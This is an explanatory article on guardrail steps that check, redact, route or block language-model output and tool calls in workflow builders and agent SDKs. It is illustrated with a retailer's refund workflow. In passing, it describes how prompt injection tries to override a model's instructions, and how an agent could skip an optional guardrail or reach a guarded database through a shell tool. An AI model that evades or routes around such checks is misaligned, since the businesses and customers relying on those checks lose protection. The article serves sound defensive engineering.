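# Guardrail steps that route, redact or block AI output before it reaches a CRM, database or messaging system

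## What a guardrail step does in an automated workflow

A guardrail step checks a piece of text or a proposed action in an automated workflow or AI agent run and returns a result that later steps depend on. Companies place these steps between a large language model and the systems that store or send its output, such as databases, email and chat services, and the customer relationship management (CRM) system, which holds the history of a company's dealings with each customer. Unchecked output can put a card number into a shared record or a false promise into a customer's inbox, leaving someone to find and repair the damage. A guardrail step can catch such errors before the output is stored or sent. Its effectiveness depends on where it sits in the workflow and what the workflow does with its result.

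### Workflows, agents and tool calls

Zapier, which connects several thousand business applications, defines a trigger as an event that starts a workflow and an action as an event that the workflow performs. The trigger might be a new email, a submitted form or the end of a recorded call. Each later step can use data from the trigger and from the steps before it. Where a workflow uses AI, one step sends some of these data to a language model with an instruction, such as "summarise this message", and later steps store or send the text that the model returns. A later step that changes something outside the workflow is called a downstream action. The person who built the workflow fixed the order of the steps in advance, so the model does not determine which system receives its text.

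Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, which follow predefined code paths, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* defines tools as external functions or programming interfaces that the agent can use to take action. To use one, the model produces a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with given arguments, such as a refund function with an order number and an amount. The surrounding software runs the function and returns the result to the model, which then produces another call or a final answer. Nobody can list the actions of such a run, or their order, beforehand. Not everyone uses the word "agent" this way. In a commentary on Anthropic's post, also titled *Building effective agents*, the programmer Willison complained that most people who use the term assume that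 everyone else shares their definition.

A retailer might automate its handling of complaints. A customer emails to say that a kettle arrived broken, which triggers the workflow. A language model receives the email and the order details and drafts a reply to the customer and a case note for the staff. The workflow then performs three downstream actions in order: it writes the case note to the CRM, sets a refund field in the orders database, and emails the reply to the customer. In the agent version, the model has three tools instead of the three fixed steps. It might look up the order first, set the refund before writing the note, or never write the note. Anthropic names customer support as a natural use for agents partly because software can carry out refunds and ticket updates directly. This is also why mistakes in this setting cost money.

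### Where a check can sit

A guardrail step can check a customer's email before the model receives it. This can keep personal data from reaching an outside model provider, and it can stop a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker writes to override the model's instructions. *AI Guardrails* (Spector, 2026), a guide to Zapier's product, describes a workflow in which a user submits a message through a public form and the guardrail step tests it for injection. If the step detects one, the workflow stops before ChatGPT receives anything. Nothing outside the workflow has changed by then, so there is nothing to undo. But a check at this stage cannot assess the model's reply, which has not been written yet. An honest complaint about a kettle can still lead the model to promise a refund that the retailer's policy forbids.

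Zapier tells builders to put the step after the model has written its drafts, when none of the three downstream actions has run yet. n8n's *Guardrails*, the manual page for the equivalent step in another workflow builder, covers both positions. A check on the drafts can catch a card number that the model copied from the email into the case note, or an insult in the reply. But it covers only the text that the builder connects to it. If the builder connects the reply and forgets the case note, the note goes to the CRM unchecked.

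A guardrail that checks only text can also miss a mistaken action, such as issuing the wrong refund. When Microsoft presented its Agent Control Specification, an open format for rules about agents, it noted that classifiers often receive isolated text with no information about which tool is about to run. Suppose the model's reply confirms a $4,000 refund for a $40 kettle. Detectors for personal data, abuse and attacks would all pass the reply because it contains none of them.

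A check immediately before an action can examine the values the action will use, for example by comparing the amount with the order total or the recipient's address with the customer's. In Microsoft's example, an email agent must not write to outsiders, so a rule denies any proposed tool call with an external recipient, whatever the message contains. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* likewise advises developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect, because OpenAI's software runs input checks only for the first agent in a chain and output checks only for the agent that produces the final answer. An agent in the middle could therefore act without either check.

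When each action is checked just before it runs, a check can fail after earlier actions have taken effect. If the check before the email finds a violation, the CRM already holds the case note and the database already shows the refund, but the customer gets no email. Repairing this partial execution requires compensation, a later action that corrects the effect of an earlier one. In the fixed workflow, the builder can avoid much of the problem by running every content check before the first write, because both drafts and the refund amount exist by then. The builder can't do this with an agent, because its third tool call may depend on what the second one returned.

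A check that runs after an action can't stop that action, but it can control the next one. For example, an agent might look up an order before emailing a customer, and the database might also return another customer's address. A check on that response can keep the address out of the model's next prompt, and therefore out of the email. A check that runs after the email is sent can only flag the problem. Microsoft's Foundry platform supports checks at four points: user input, tool call, tool response and output. The Agent Control Specification has eight, adding checks before and after each model call and at the start and end of the run.

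All of this assumes a blocking check, which finishes before the protected step starts. Some products also offer parallel checks, which run at the same time as the protected step, so placing a check earlier in the diagram doesn't guarantee that it finishes first. The check also has to run. In a fixed Zapier workflow it runs like any other step, but Zapier says that in its agents the guardrail is a tool, which the builder instructs the agent to use in the prompt. The protection then depends on the model following its instructions, and prompt injection tries to make the model disregard them.

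### Detectors and the five responses

A guardrail step uses a detector, which is a rule, classifier or language model that searches for one kind of problem. A rule can be as simple as a keyword list or text pattern, both of which n8n offers. For personal data, Zapier sends the text to Amazon's Comprehend service, a classifier that recognises more than 30 types of personal information and gives each detection a confidence score. For prompt injection, it uses Amazon's Bedrock service and a language model because, as Spector explains, classifiers suit well-defined categories while language models handle evasive or context-dependent text better. The detector returns structured output, typically a pass/fail flag, a category or a score, so that ordinary software can branch on it. If it returns a score, a threshold determines which scores count as violations.

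Detecting a problem does not by itself change what the workflow does. Spector explains that a builder can set Zapier's step to let the workflow continue even when it finds a problem. The result then stays in the step's output until a later step uses it. The builder decides separately what that later step does, and the options across the products fall into five types.

The workflow can pass the item, which then continues unchanged. Passing includes milder settings that record the problem, such as the "log" action in *Out-of-the-box guardrails*, a manual page from UiPath, another automation vendor, or the "warn" verdict in Microsoft's specification. A log entry helps staff afterwards, but the customer still receives the same email.

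Redaction replaces or removes the flagged part and lets the rest continue. The retailer's case note would reach the CRM with a placeholder instead of the card number. This works only when the detector can locate where the problem begins and ends. A hostile tone or an unauthorised promise may run through a whole paragraph, and deleting one phrase could leave a reply that makes no sense. n8n offers replacement only for web addresses, secret keys, personal data and text patterns that the builder defines, all of which a program can locate exactly.

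A guardrail step can also route an item down a different path. In one of Spector's examples, a summary without personal data goes into a shared spreadsheet. If the summary contains personal data, the workflow keeps it out of the sheet and emails the form's owner instead. The retailer might send furious complaints to a senior employee's queue and send the model's reply only to calmer customers.

Products differ in how much a block stops. By default, OpenAI's open-source guardrails package rejects only the offending tool call, so the agent keeps running and can explain the refusal to the user. The package can also be set to halt the whole run. If the guardrail rejects only the $4,000 refund, the retailer's agent can still apologise to the customer, but it can also try again with a smaller amount, such as $400.

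Escalation holds the item or action until a person decides. OpenAI says that in its agent software, the run records a request for approval instead of executing the tool, and returns its saved state to the application. Once someone has approved or rejected the request, the application resumes the same run from that state, even if the decision took days. Escalation is easily confused with a block that sends a notification. For example, Spector describes a recruiting workflow that stops when it finds a passport number in an application and alerts the recruiters through Slack, a workplace chat service. Spector describes no paused run that the recruiters' approval would restart, so they have to carry the application forward themselves.

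The right response also depends on where the output is going. Staff need a customer's phone number in the CRM so they can call back, but emailing that number to a third party is a leak. A workflow can therefore run the same detector before both actions, allowing the CRM update and blocking the email.

### Origins

The responses are older than language models. Companies had long used data-loss-prevention software to scan outgoing email and file transfers for sensitive material. Liu and Kuhn (2010), in *Data Loss Prevention*, attributed the demand to volume, since a typical enterprise handled millions of emails a day while holding data that customers and regulators expected it to protect. Email was convenient to filter because, as Securosis' *Understanding and Selecting a DLP Solution* (2007) pointed out, mail servers store each message before forwarding it, so a filter can quarantine a message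 without the complexity of interrupting live traffic. A workflow has the same advantage, since the model's text waits between steps. Securosis' *DLP Selection Process* lists blocking, encryption and quarantine for approval among the usual enforcement options. Microsoft's *Mail flow rule actions in Exchange Online* lets an administrator forward a message to a moderator, redirect it or reject it, which are close counterparts of escalating, routing and blocking. Toolkits for language models followed in 2023. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023), in *NeMo Guardrails*, presented NVIDIA's open-source software, which sits between the user and the model, checks messages in both directions, and leaves the developer to program what follows a flag. The survey *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) described it alongside a second toolkit, Guardrails AI. Workflow vendors then built such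 checks into their own products. n8n's *Release notes 1.x* date its Guardrails step to version 1.119.0, released on 3 November 2025, with default settings that n8n adapted from OpenAI's package. Zapier launched its version on 30 March 2026, as destinationCRM's *Zapier Launches AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that day. Zapier's announcement called the feature unique in the automation field, although n8n had shipped a comparable step almost five months earlier.

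### What each kind of evidence can show

Vendors' documentation shows which checks and responses a product offers and how the vendor intends them to work, but not whether the running software behaves that way. Checking that requires reading the code or measuring it in operation, which can settle whether a particular version lets a refund go through before the check has finished. A bug report is also evidence of how the software behaves, but it shows only that a failure can happen, not that it is common.

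The retailer can use theory to calculate which threshold costs least if it can estimate the cost of a missed card number and of a needlessly delayed reply. Those estimates are assumptions in the calculation, so the retailer has to get them from another source.

The blocking rates measured in an experiment depend on the material tested. Rebedea and colleagues report that with checks on both input and output, a system running gpt-3.5-turbo blocked close to 99% of harmful prompts, up from 93% without the checks, but also blocked 2% of helpful ones. They had selected the prompts with the highest harmfulness scores and matched them with an equal number of helpful requests. A complaints inbox would have a very different mix. If 10,000 emails contained ten attacks, the same rates would produce about ten correct flags and two hundred false ones, and the attacks might well be subtler than the test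 prompts.

Unlike experiments, field reports cover real customers and money, tired reviewers, and failures that nobody thought to test for. They seldom include the number of runs in which nothing went wrong, so readers usually can't calculate a failure rate from them. The company involved also often decides how much to publish.

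## Guardrail steps in workflow builders: what the documentation specifies

A retailer that wants to keep card numbers out of its case notes has to pick a detector, decide what happens when it finds one, and connect that decision to the steps that write and send data. Workflow builders divide this work differently. Zapier's guardrail step mostly reports what it finds, and the user adds other steps to act on the result. n8n's step sends each item down one of two branches or rewrites the text. Someone who confuses the two approaches can build a workflow that detects a card number but still stores it.

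### Zapier's five actions

Each action in Zapier's AI Guardrails checks for one kind of problem, so two kinds of check require two steps. Zapier labels the actions "ML" if they send text to Comprehend and "LLM" if they send it to Bedrock. Toxicity detection, which checks for hate speech, threats and insults, comes in both versions. The table combines Zapier's descriptions of the results with the input fields listed on its integration page.

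| Action | Amazon service | Result | Option to throw an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect personal data | Comprehend | Pass/fail status and the types found | Yes |
| Detect sentiment | Comprehend | Positive, negative, neutral or mixed, with a confidence score for each | No |
| Detect toxicity (ML) | Comprehend | Toxicity score and the labels found | Yes |
| Detect toxicity (LLM) | Bedrock | Whether toxicity was found, its types and confidence scores | Yes |
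| Detect prompt attack | Bedrock | Detection status and a recommended action | Yes |

The personal-data action scans for every type by default, including names and email addresses. With that setting, a case note that names the customer would fail. The retailer would do better to select card and bank details but not names. Zapier supports this action only in English and Spanish, so the retailer can't rely on it for a complaint in French.

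When Zapier launched the product, it announced that workflows could block or redact the personal data they detected. But its description of the action lists only a status and the types of data found, not a redacted copy of the text. A retailer that wants card numbers replaced will probably need to add a separate step to do it.

### What the detectors return

A step that replaces a card number needs the number's position in the text, which Amazon Comprehend provides. According to AWS's *DetectPiiEntities* reference page, the response lists each piece of personal data with its type, a confidence score and the positions where the match begins and ends. It does not include the matched text.

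Suppose the model writes this case note: "Ana Ruiz reports a broken kettle. Card: 4111 1111 1111 1111." The example below uses AWS's format with invented scores.

```json
{
  "Entities": [
    {
      "Score": 0.9987,
      "Type": "NAME",
      "BeginOffset": 0,
      "EndOffset": 8
    },
    {
      "Score": 0.9994,
      "Type": "CREDIT_DEBIT_NUMBER",
      "BeginOffset": 40,
      "EndOffset": 59
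    }
  ]
}
```

Positions count from zero, so the name runs from 0 to 7 and the card number from 40 to 58, where the end value is one past the last character. AWS's *PiiEntity* defines the end value as the position of the last character itself, but in AWS's own sample output, "Zhang Wei", a nine-character name that starts at position 6, ends at 15, which is one past its last character. A programmer who followed the written definition would also delete the comma after the name. The same sample flags "July 31st" as a date with a score above 0.9999. The score measures Comprehend's confidence that the text is a date and does not measure whether a date in a case note does any harm.

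AWS's *ApplyGuardrail* documents a request that runs a Bedrock guardrail on a given text. The response gives an overall action, either "NONE" or "GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED", and groups the findings by kind of policy. For each content filter, one field shows whether it detected something and another shows the action taken, so a program can tell a detection from a block. AWS's *apply_guardrail* lists the possible confidence values as NONE, LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH, including for the prompt attack filter. Because these values are words, a later step can't compare them with a numeric threshold such as 0.8.

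AWS also has a second Bedrock format, *GuardrailChecksResults*, with separate entries for content filters, prompt attacks and sensitive information, so knowing that Zapier uses Bedrock is not enough to predict which fields a Zapier step will return. The builder has to run the step on a test message and check the output before writing conditions that depend on it.

Some vendors include the same field in the result of every check. Celigo's workflow builder, for example, returns a true/false value called "flagged" for every record, whatever the type of policy, and customers cannot change the format. Depending on the policy, the result may also include categories, types of personal data or a short explanation. Later steps can branch on "flagged" without interpreting a model's prose.

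A detector result can contain the sensitive data it detected. Bedrock's entries for personal data have a field for the matched text. If the retailer copied a whole result into a Slack alert, the alert would include the card number that the workflow had kept out of the CRM.

### How a Zapier workflow uses the result

Four of Zapier's five actions have a setting whose name begins "Throw Error if" and ends with the problem. According to Spector's guide, setting it to True stops the workflow, while False leaves the decision to later steps.

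Zapier's general rules for errors leave some doubt about whether the True setting would stop the CRM step in the retailer's workflow. According to Zapier's *Review run statuses in Zaps*, an error in one step also gives an errored status to later steps that depend on fields from it. Zapier doesn't promise the same for later steps that use none of those fields. The retailer's CRM step takes the case note from the language model's step and uses no data from the guardrail step between them, so it could run even after the guardrail step has thrown its error.

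Users have reported this behaviour with other steps. On Zapier's forum, speculo's post *How to make action step failing to run cause all other steps* describes workflows that send sales leads to a CRM. When the CRM step failed, often because the contact already existed, the steps that counted the lead and sent notifications still ran. *When an action stops/errors, subsequent actions are now running* describes a spreadsheet that recorded a new user whom the previous step had failed to create. Neither case involved a guardrail step, and Zapier may treat errors from its own guardrails differently. The retailer still has good reason to test the True setting before relying on it with card numbers.

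The adviser who answered speculo recommended a Filter step, which lets a workflow continue only if a condition holds. If the condition fails, Zapier runs none of the later steps, whichever fields they use. Judging by the documentation alone, it is safer to set "Throw Error if" to False and follow the guardrail with a filter that requires a pass.

A filter can only stop the run. To do something else with a flagged item, such as emailing a supervisor, the builder uses a path step, which splits the workflow into branches with their own conditions. A path step also requires the False setting. According to Zapier's *Set up custom error handling*, a step that errors generates no output, and a path that depends on fields from that step does not run. A retailer that chose True and then built a "personal data found" branch would never receive the alert. Spector writes that the results appear in the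 action's output under either setting, which seems to conflict with this rule.

With the True setting, the builder can instead attach an error handler, an alternative branch that runs when the step errors. The only field the handler receives from that step is the error message, which may not identify the types of data that caused the check to fail. Adding a handler also turns off Zapier's automatic replay of errors for that workflow and stops its error notification emails.

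Using errors to block output can also shut down the whole workflow. Zapier's *Error handling* warns developers that Zapier turns off a workflow if 95% of its runs in the last seven days ended in an error, and that the workflow stays off until a user turns it back on. If nearly all submissions to a public form are attacks, a guardrail that correctly blocks them could push the workflow to that threshold. Filtered runs have a different status, and errors that a handler deals with do not count.

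Zapier's run history can also be misleading. When a path's condition is not met, Zapier labels that path "Filtered" but labels the whole run "Successful" if the other steps worked. A manager counting successful runs would include those in which the guardrail kept the case note out of the CRM.

For escalation, Zapier has a Human in the Loop step, and the run has the status "Needs review" until someone makes a decision. If someone deletes the run before then, it never finishes and its record disappears, so a customer complaint waiting for review would get neither a reply nor a rejection. Deleting a finished run removes only its record, and anything the run wrote to the CRM remains.

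### n8n's two operations

n8n builds the branching into the guardrail step itself. With the operation Check Text for Violations, clean items leave by a Pass branch, and any violation sends the item to a Fail branch. The builder can connect the CRM step to Pass and a supervisor's queue to Fail, without a separate filter. Because one violation is enough, a builder who combines several detectors in one step gets the same Fail branch for an insult and for a leaked password. Treating them differently takes separate steps or a further condition after the Fail branch.

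n8n offers nine detectors. Keywords and custom text patterns find exact matches. Others look for personal data, secret keys such as passwords to other software, and web addresses. The remaining four judge meaning: jailbreak attempts, which try to get around a model's safety rules; sexual or otherwise unsuitable content; text outside an allowed topic; and a custom check that the builder describes in a prompt. The retailer could use the custom check to look for promises of compensation, which no list of words would reliably catch.

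In n8n, the checks that judge meaning need a language model, which the builder connects to the step. The builder therefore chooses which model provider receives the customer's text, and the quality of the check depends partly on that choice. Zapier has already chosen the Amazon service for its customers. The n8n builder can also rewrite the prompts. The checks share one system message that sets how the model applies thresholds and formats its answer, so editing it to improve one check can change how the others behave.

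The web-address detector treats every address as a violation unless the builder has added it to a list of exceptions. A reply that contains a parcel-tracking link would fail until the retailer added the courier's site, and links to subdomains of that site would need another setting. The builder can also reject addresses that contain a username and password.

n8n's second operation, Sanitize Text, replaces whatever it detects with placeholders and lets the item continue. The retailer might want to replace phone numbers but block any note that contains a card number. The order of the steps then becomes important. If Sanitize Text runs first and covers both types, the later check will find no card number and pass the note.

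### ByteChef and Langflow

ByteChef, a workflow builder whose guardrails attach to an AI agent step, sets a fixed order for checking and masking. According to its documentation, the software first checks the original input for violations and, if it finds one, sends nothing to the model. Otherwise, it masks sensitive values in the input and calls the model. It handles the model's response in the reverse order, masking it first and then checking the masked version.

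The same detector can therefore affect input and output differently. If the retailer attaches the personal-data detector to both the check and the masking, a customer who types a card number gets a refusal, because the check runs on the original text. If the model's reply contains the same number, the masking replaces it with a placeholder before the check runs, and the reply is sent. ByteChef recommends a simpler approach of blocking hostile input and masking accidental leaks.

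When a guardrail blocks an agent step in ByteChef, the step still returns a refusal message, which by default is a sentence about content policy. It also returns an object that includes the detector's name and the number of matches but not the matched text. To send blocked items elsewhere, the user adds a condition that checks whether this object exists. Without that condition, the next step might email the refusal to the customer or save it as the case note.

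Langflow, a visual tool for building language-model applications, has Pass and Fail outputs like n8n's, and the Fail output includes a reason. In its default mode, it stops at the first violation, so a draft with two problems gets a reason for only one. Another mode uses fixed rules without a model and reports categories that need judgement as unverified. In the rule-based modes, the builder can set two thresholds. A finding above the upper threshold sends the text to Fail. For findings between the two, the builder chooses whether to block, clean or pass the text. Langflow checks cleaned text again with fixed rules and sends it to Pass only if it passes that check. If Langflow cannot locate a finding precisely, it blocks the text because it has no span to remove.

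### Why a "stricter" threshold can flag fewer items

n8n defines the threshold for its jailbreak detector as the confidence required to flag a text, on a scale from 0 to 1, and adds that "A higher threshold is stricter." Suppose the model gives an email a score of 0.75. With a threshold of 0.7 the step flags the email. With a threshold of 0.9 the same email passes. By n8n's own definition, raising the number flags fewer texts, so a builder who took "stricter" to mean "blocks more" would weaken the protection while trying to strengthen it.

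UiPath also calls a higher threshold stricter, but explains that it gives fewer false positives, while a lower one makes detection more sensitive. On this reading, a stricter detector needs more evidence before it flags something. n8n's sentence makes sense if it uses the word the same way, though the manual doesn't say so.

Langflow uses "strict" in the opposite sense from n8n. Its slider shows strictness as 1 minus the threshold, so a stored threshold of 0.75 appears as 0.25, and moving the slider to the right flags more. Someone who copied 0.9 from an n8n jailbreak check into Langflow's slider would set a threshold of 0.1, which would flag almost anything suspicious, the opposite of its effect in n8n.

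ByteChef tells builders to lower the threshold to catch more borderline cases and raise it to reduce false positives. But the model returns both a score and a true/false verdict, and ByteChef counts a violation if the verdict is true or the score reaches the threshold, which is 0.7 by default. If the model returns "true" with a score of 0.6, the step blocks the text even at a threshold of 0.95. Raising the threshold spares only texts with a high score and a false verdict, and there will be few of those if the model's scores and verdicts are consistent. A builder troubled by false positives would probably have more success rewriting the prompt.

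Zapier advises builders to consider the confidence scores for personal data, but its integration page lists no threshold field for that action. To ignore low-confidence detections, a builder would have to compare the scores in a later filter, again with "Throw Error if" set to False.

### Deleting, replacing and restoring sensitive values

The simplest form of redaction deletes the matched text. "Call Ana on 555 0142 after six" becomes "Call Ana on after six", and a colleague who reads it can't tell whether the customer left a phone number, an email address or nothing.

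A typed placeholder shows what kind of information was removed. From "Call Ana on <PHONE_NUMBER> after six", a colleague can tell that a number exists and that the original complaint may contain it. Detectors can overlap, for instance when one matches an email address and another matches the domain inside it as a web address. According to ByteChef's *Sanitize Text*, the software collects the matches from most of its rule-based detectors, merges them and replaces the longest first, so the email address becomes one placeholder instead of fragments of two. Custom text patterns are an exception, since ByteChef replaces their matches immediately and detectors further down the list process the changed text. If any detector in the masking step fails to run, ByteChef withholds the whole text, because a partly masked note could still contain a card number.

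When a model's reply arrives in pieces, as it does in live chat, ByteChef masks each piece separately. If a card number is split across two pieces, neither contains the complete number, so ByteChef doesn't mask it.

Some placeholders keep part of the value. In an example from Workato, another automation vendor, a redacted US social security number keeps its last four digits. This helps staff confirm that they have the right customer, but it also means storing part of the number. Workato lets customers choose, for each type of data, whether to block it, redact it permanently or replace it with a reversible token.

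Permanent placeholders can also merge things that should stay distinct. *Protect sensitive data from AI agents with a redaction proxy*, by an engineer at the French cloud company OVHcloud, describes his first attempt, a script that replaced the addresses of two different servers with the same label. When a question concerned one of the servers, the model could not distinguish between them. His solution was Pookie, a program that sits between a company's AI tool and an outside model provider. It replaces each value with a typed and numbered placeholder, such as "[IP #1]", and reuses it whenever that value recurs in the session. Pookie then restores the real values in the model's answer before the user sees it.

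Reversible placeholders address the retailer's first problem, keeping personal data from the model provider, but not the second, because the case note contains the card number again once the program restores it. A check for card numbers therefore has to run after the restoration and before the CRM write. Pookie does not yet detect names and postal addresses, and it can miss a passphrase made of ordinary words. In a live demonstration, it also wrongly identified a text pattern as a password and hid it.

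A placeholder does the most damage when it replaces a value that another step needs. Suppose the retailer sends the model's complete output, including the customer's email address, through Sanitize Text. The CRM step then writes "<EMAIL_ADDRESS>" over the correct address. The next step reads the address from the CRM and fails to send the reply, but the refund has already gone through, and staff can no longer find the correct address in the customer's record.

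If the CRM accepts the placeholder as an email address, the error can spread to other customers' records. Many workflows look up a contact by email address and create a new one if they find none; the adviser on Zapier's forum suggested this step to speculo. The first redacted complaint would create a contact whose address is "<EMAIL_ADDRESS>". The second, from another customer, would match that contact, and the workflow would add the second customer's case note to the first one's record, even though every step would show as successful.

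Numbered placeholders would not prevent this, because Pookie keeps its numbering consistent only within a session. "[EMAIL #1]" could stand for one customer on Monday and another on Tuesday. The retailer can avoid the problem by redacting only free text, such as the body of the case note, and taking the customer number and email address directly from the order record. Later steps then never rely on the model's text to find a person.

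### What remains after a blocked write

A guardrail step has to receive the card number to find it, and Zapier records what its steps receive, even if the guardrail then blocks the CRM write. The text, including any personal data, stays in Zapier's logs for 7 days and in the Zapier customer's run history for 29 to 69 days. Zapier's *Data Retention/Deletion/Export* specifies up to four more months in backups. The run history would also hold the number in the sender's original email and in the model's draft, since both passed through the workflow before the check.

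Zapier keeps run data for 29 to 69 days because it deletes old data only once a month. According to its *Data Privacy Overview*, it does this on the first Monday of each month and keeps data from the current and previous months. In its example, data from January remain until Monday 4 March. A card number that the guardrail blocked on 2 January would therefore stay in the run history for two months.

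In its launch notice, however, Zapier states that AI Guardrails "does not retain any data" and does not store content after the action completes. This may cover only the detection service, while the surrounding workflow keeps its usual history. The main help page specifically includes AI Guardrails in its retention periods for logs and run history, so a retailer with legal duties over card data should plan on the longer periods.

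Customers on Zapier's Company and Enterprise plans can shorten how long runs stay in their account to between 7 and 30 days. Others can delete runs by hand. In March 2026, Stronz asked about automating this in *Is there a way to automatically delete Zap history for privacy*, and a Zapier community manager replied that users could delete runs in bulk but not yet schedule the deletion. After a manual deletion, copies in logs and backups remain until they expire on their own schedule.

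Whether other copies exist depends on how the builder uses the result. Langflow warns that its Result Data output can contain the original text and should go only to suitable destinations. In Spector's spreadsheet example, the workflow emails details of the personal data it found to the form's owner. If those details include the values themselves, the guardrail has moved the data from a spreadsheet to an inbox, where Zapier's deletion schedule doesn't apply.

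### Testing what the documentation leaves open

None of these vendors documents how often its detectors miss card numbers or flag harmless notes. Zapier acknowledges both kinds of error, names unusual formatting and sarcasm among the causes, and tells customers to test with their own data. Accuracy also depends on things the vendor doesn't control, such as which language model an n8n user connects.

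Zapier's pages also don't make clear whether the True setting stops every later step. The retailer can test this in its own workflow in a few minutes by putting an invented card number in a test message, setting "Throw Error if" to True, and pointing the next step at an empty spreadsheet. If a row appears, the setting did not stop the write. The number should be invented because Zapier stores the data from such tests until someone deletes the workflow.

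## Checks around an agent's tool calls: what the documentation specifies

In Zapier's agents, unlike its fixed workflows, the guardrail is a tool that the agent can choose whether to call. Suppose the retailer instructs the agent to check every reply for personal data before sending it. The agent could still skip the check, check one draft and send another, or send a reply despite a warning about a card number. The email tool would work each time because it doesn't depend on the guardrail's result.

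Zapier also offers the guardrails through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI applications such as Claude and the code editor Cursor call outside tools. The check is optional there too. If the application's email tool comes from another company, the message doesn't pass through Zapier, so Zapier can't stop it.

When a check is enforced, the software around the model runs it every time the agent attempts the action, and performs the action only if the check allows it. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, chose this approach for its employees' agents. According to Cloudflare's *WriteGuard*, the company could not rely on every employee to configure every agent correctly or watch every tool call. It built controls for the MCP servers that provide the tools before giving agents wider permission to change data.

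Even an enforced check covers only the steps where the software runs it. AWS lets administrators make Bedrock guardrails mandatory for every model call in an account, but agents also run tools and collect data from other systems. AWS therefore describes adding checks to the agent's own software, with different guardrails for different tools. A retailer that has only Zapier's guardrail can enforce a check by removing the agent's email tool and sending its drafts through a fixed workflow.

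### Which calls OpenAI's guardrails cover

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a code library for building agents, enforces its checks, but each type runs only at certain points. Suppose the retailer uses one agent to read the complaint, a second to issue the refund and a third to write the reply. Input guardrails run only for the first agent and output guardrails only for the last. If the retailer attaches both to the refund agent, neither will run, although someone reading the code would think the refund had two checks.

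A tool guardrail belongs to a particular tool and runs every time an agent calls that tool, so it would cover the refund. Of the three outcomes OpenAI defines, "allow" lets the call continue, "rejectContent" skips the call and sends the model a message instead, and "throwException" raises an error that halts the run.

OpenAI's sample code rejects any call whose text contains "sk-", the start of many secret keys, and returns an instruction to remove secrets first. The model can then correct the text and call the tool again. Allowing a retry would suit a case note that contains a card number. If the agent tries to send a refund to an unknown bank account, the retailer would do better to raise an error so that the model doesn't try a different account.

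A tool guardrail can also check the result after the tool has run. It can replace the result with a message, but it can't reverse what the tool did. OpenAI's example of such a check is named "redact_output", but it replaces the whole result even if only one word is secret. If a check like this replaces the result of a refund tool, the model receives a rejection instead of a confirmation and might issue a second refund, even though the first went through.

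These guardrails work only on function tools, which developers define in their own code. They don't cover the tools OpenAI hosts, or the SDK's built-in tools for controlling a computer, running shell commands and editing files. The Japanese edition of OpenAI's guide also lists handoffs, in which one agent passes the conversation to another, and agents used as tools by other agents as exceptions. If the retailer puts a guardrail on its "update order" function but also gives the agent a shell with access to the database, the agent can change the same order without triggering the guardrail.

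According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, the ready-made agent in its separate Guardrails package runs the prompt-injection detector before and after each tool call, but runs the other detectors only on the agent's input and final output. Suppose the agent finds a card number in an old order record and copies it into the new case note. The personal-data detector would check the customer's email and the agent's final answer, but not the note. To protect the CRM, the retailer would have to add a tool guardrail to the function that writes notes.

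Developers should also test OpenAI's examples before copying them. In OpenAI's general guide, a sample guardrail blocks a request if a checking model reports that it is maths homework. The SDK guide contains nearly the same example with the condition reversed, so the guardrail blocks requests that are *not* maths homework. A support agent that used the second version would help with maths homework and block ordinary support questions.

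### Pausing a run for approval

For some actions the retailer may want a person to decide each time. The SDK lets a developer mark a tool as needing approval. If the retailer marks its refund tool, a proposed $4,000 refund goes through four steps:

1. The model requests the refund. The SDK records a request for approval and does not run the refund function.
2. The run pauses and returns the pending request to the retailer's application, together with a saved copy of the run's state. The request includes the agent's name, the tool's name and the arguments.
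3. The application shows the request to an employee and records the decision.
4. The application resumes the same run from the saved state. If the employee approved, the refund function runs.

If the employee rejects the refund, the function doesn't run and the model receives a rejection message. According to the JavaScript edition of OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the application can write that message, which could instruct the model to apologise and promise a call from a manager. If the application doesn't provide a message, the SDK sends a default one.

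The developer can also write a rule that decides which calls need approval. The sample rule in the Python edition of OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* pauses an email if its subject contains the word "refund". The rule doesn't check the body, so an email that promised $4,000 under the subject "Your kettle" would go out without approval. A rule on the refund tool that checks the amount would be more reliable than one that searches for a word the model might not use.

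An approval normally applies to one call, but the application can also store it as permanent for that tool. The SDK then approves every later call to the tool in the same run, whatever the arguments. An employee who permanently approves the refund tool while looking at a $40 request also approves a later $4,000 request in that run. The stored approval remains in effect if the application saves the run and resumes it later.

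Several approval requests can be pending at once, and the application can settle them separately. If the employee approves the case note but leaves the refund for a manager, the SDK can write the note and pause again. The CRM may then contain a note describing a refund that the manager later rejects.

Approvals cover more tools than tool guardrails do. They work for agents used as tools, the local shell and file-editing tools, and tools on MCP servers, but not for OpenAI's hosted shell. They also work after a handoff, so they still apply to the refund agent in the middle of the chain. For some tools, including the local shell, the developer can supply code that approves or rejects a call immediately, so an approval in a run's records doesn't prove that a person saw the request.

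While a run waits for an answer, its saved state includes application data, and OpenAI warns developers not to keep secrets there unless they intend to store them with the run. It also advises saving a version number with the state, because the retailer might change the agent's prompt or tools before anyone answers. The run continues from where it stopped, so if a colleague has refunded the customer by phone in the meantime, the refund function itself has to detect that and refuse a second payment.

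### UiPath's rules before and after a tool runs

UiPath lets a builder write rules about a tool's inputs and outputs without programming. According to UiPath's *Custom guardrails*, each guardrail has one or more rules and a single action, which UiPath performs only if all the rules match. Suppose the retailer creates one guardrail with two rules, one that matches a refund of $4,000 and one that matches a recipient other than the customer. A $4,000 refund to the right customer would not trigger the action, because only the first rule matches. The retailer needs a separate guardrail for each rule to catch either problem.

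The rules can test text, numbers and true/false values. For numbers, UiPath's manual lists the same operators as for text, "contains", "starts with" and "ends with", followed by "etc." A limit on refunds needs "greater than", which is not among them, so the retailer should check that the operator exists before relying on it. Developers who use UiPath's SDK can instead write the rule in code and compare the amount with any limit. Rules that run after the tool call receive both the original inputs and the result.

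The builder chooses among four actions. Log records the match and lets the agent continue. Filter removes whole fields from the tool's input, such as the BCC field of an email, or from its output before the agent receives it. UiPath warns that the agent may perform worse without the output fields. Block prevents the tool from running and requires the builder to give a reason. UiPath recommends Block for live agents that handle sensitive data, but warns that it can make the agent fail. Escalate sends the case to a person.

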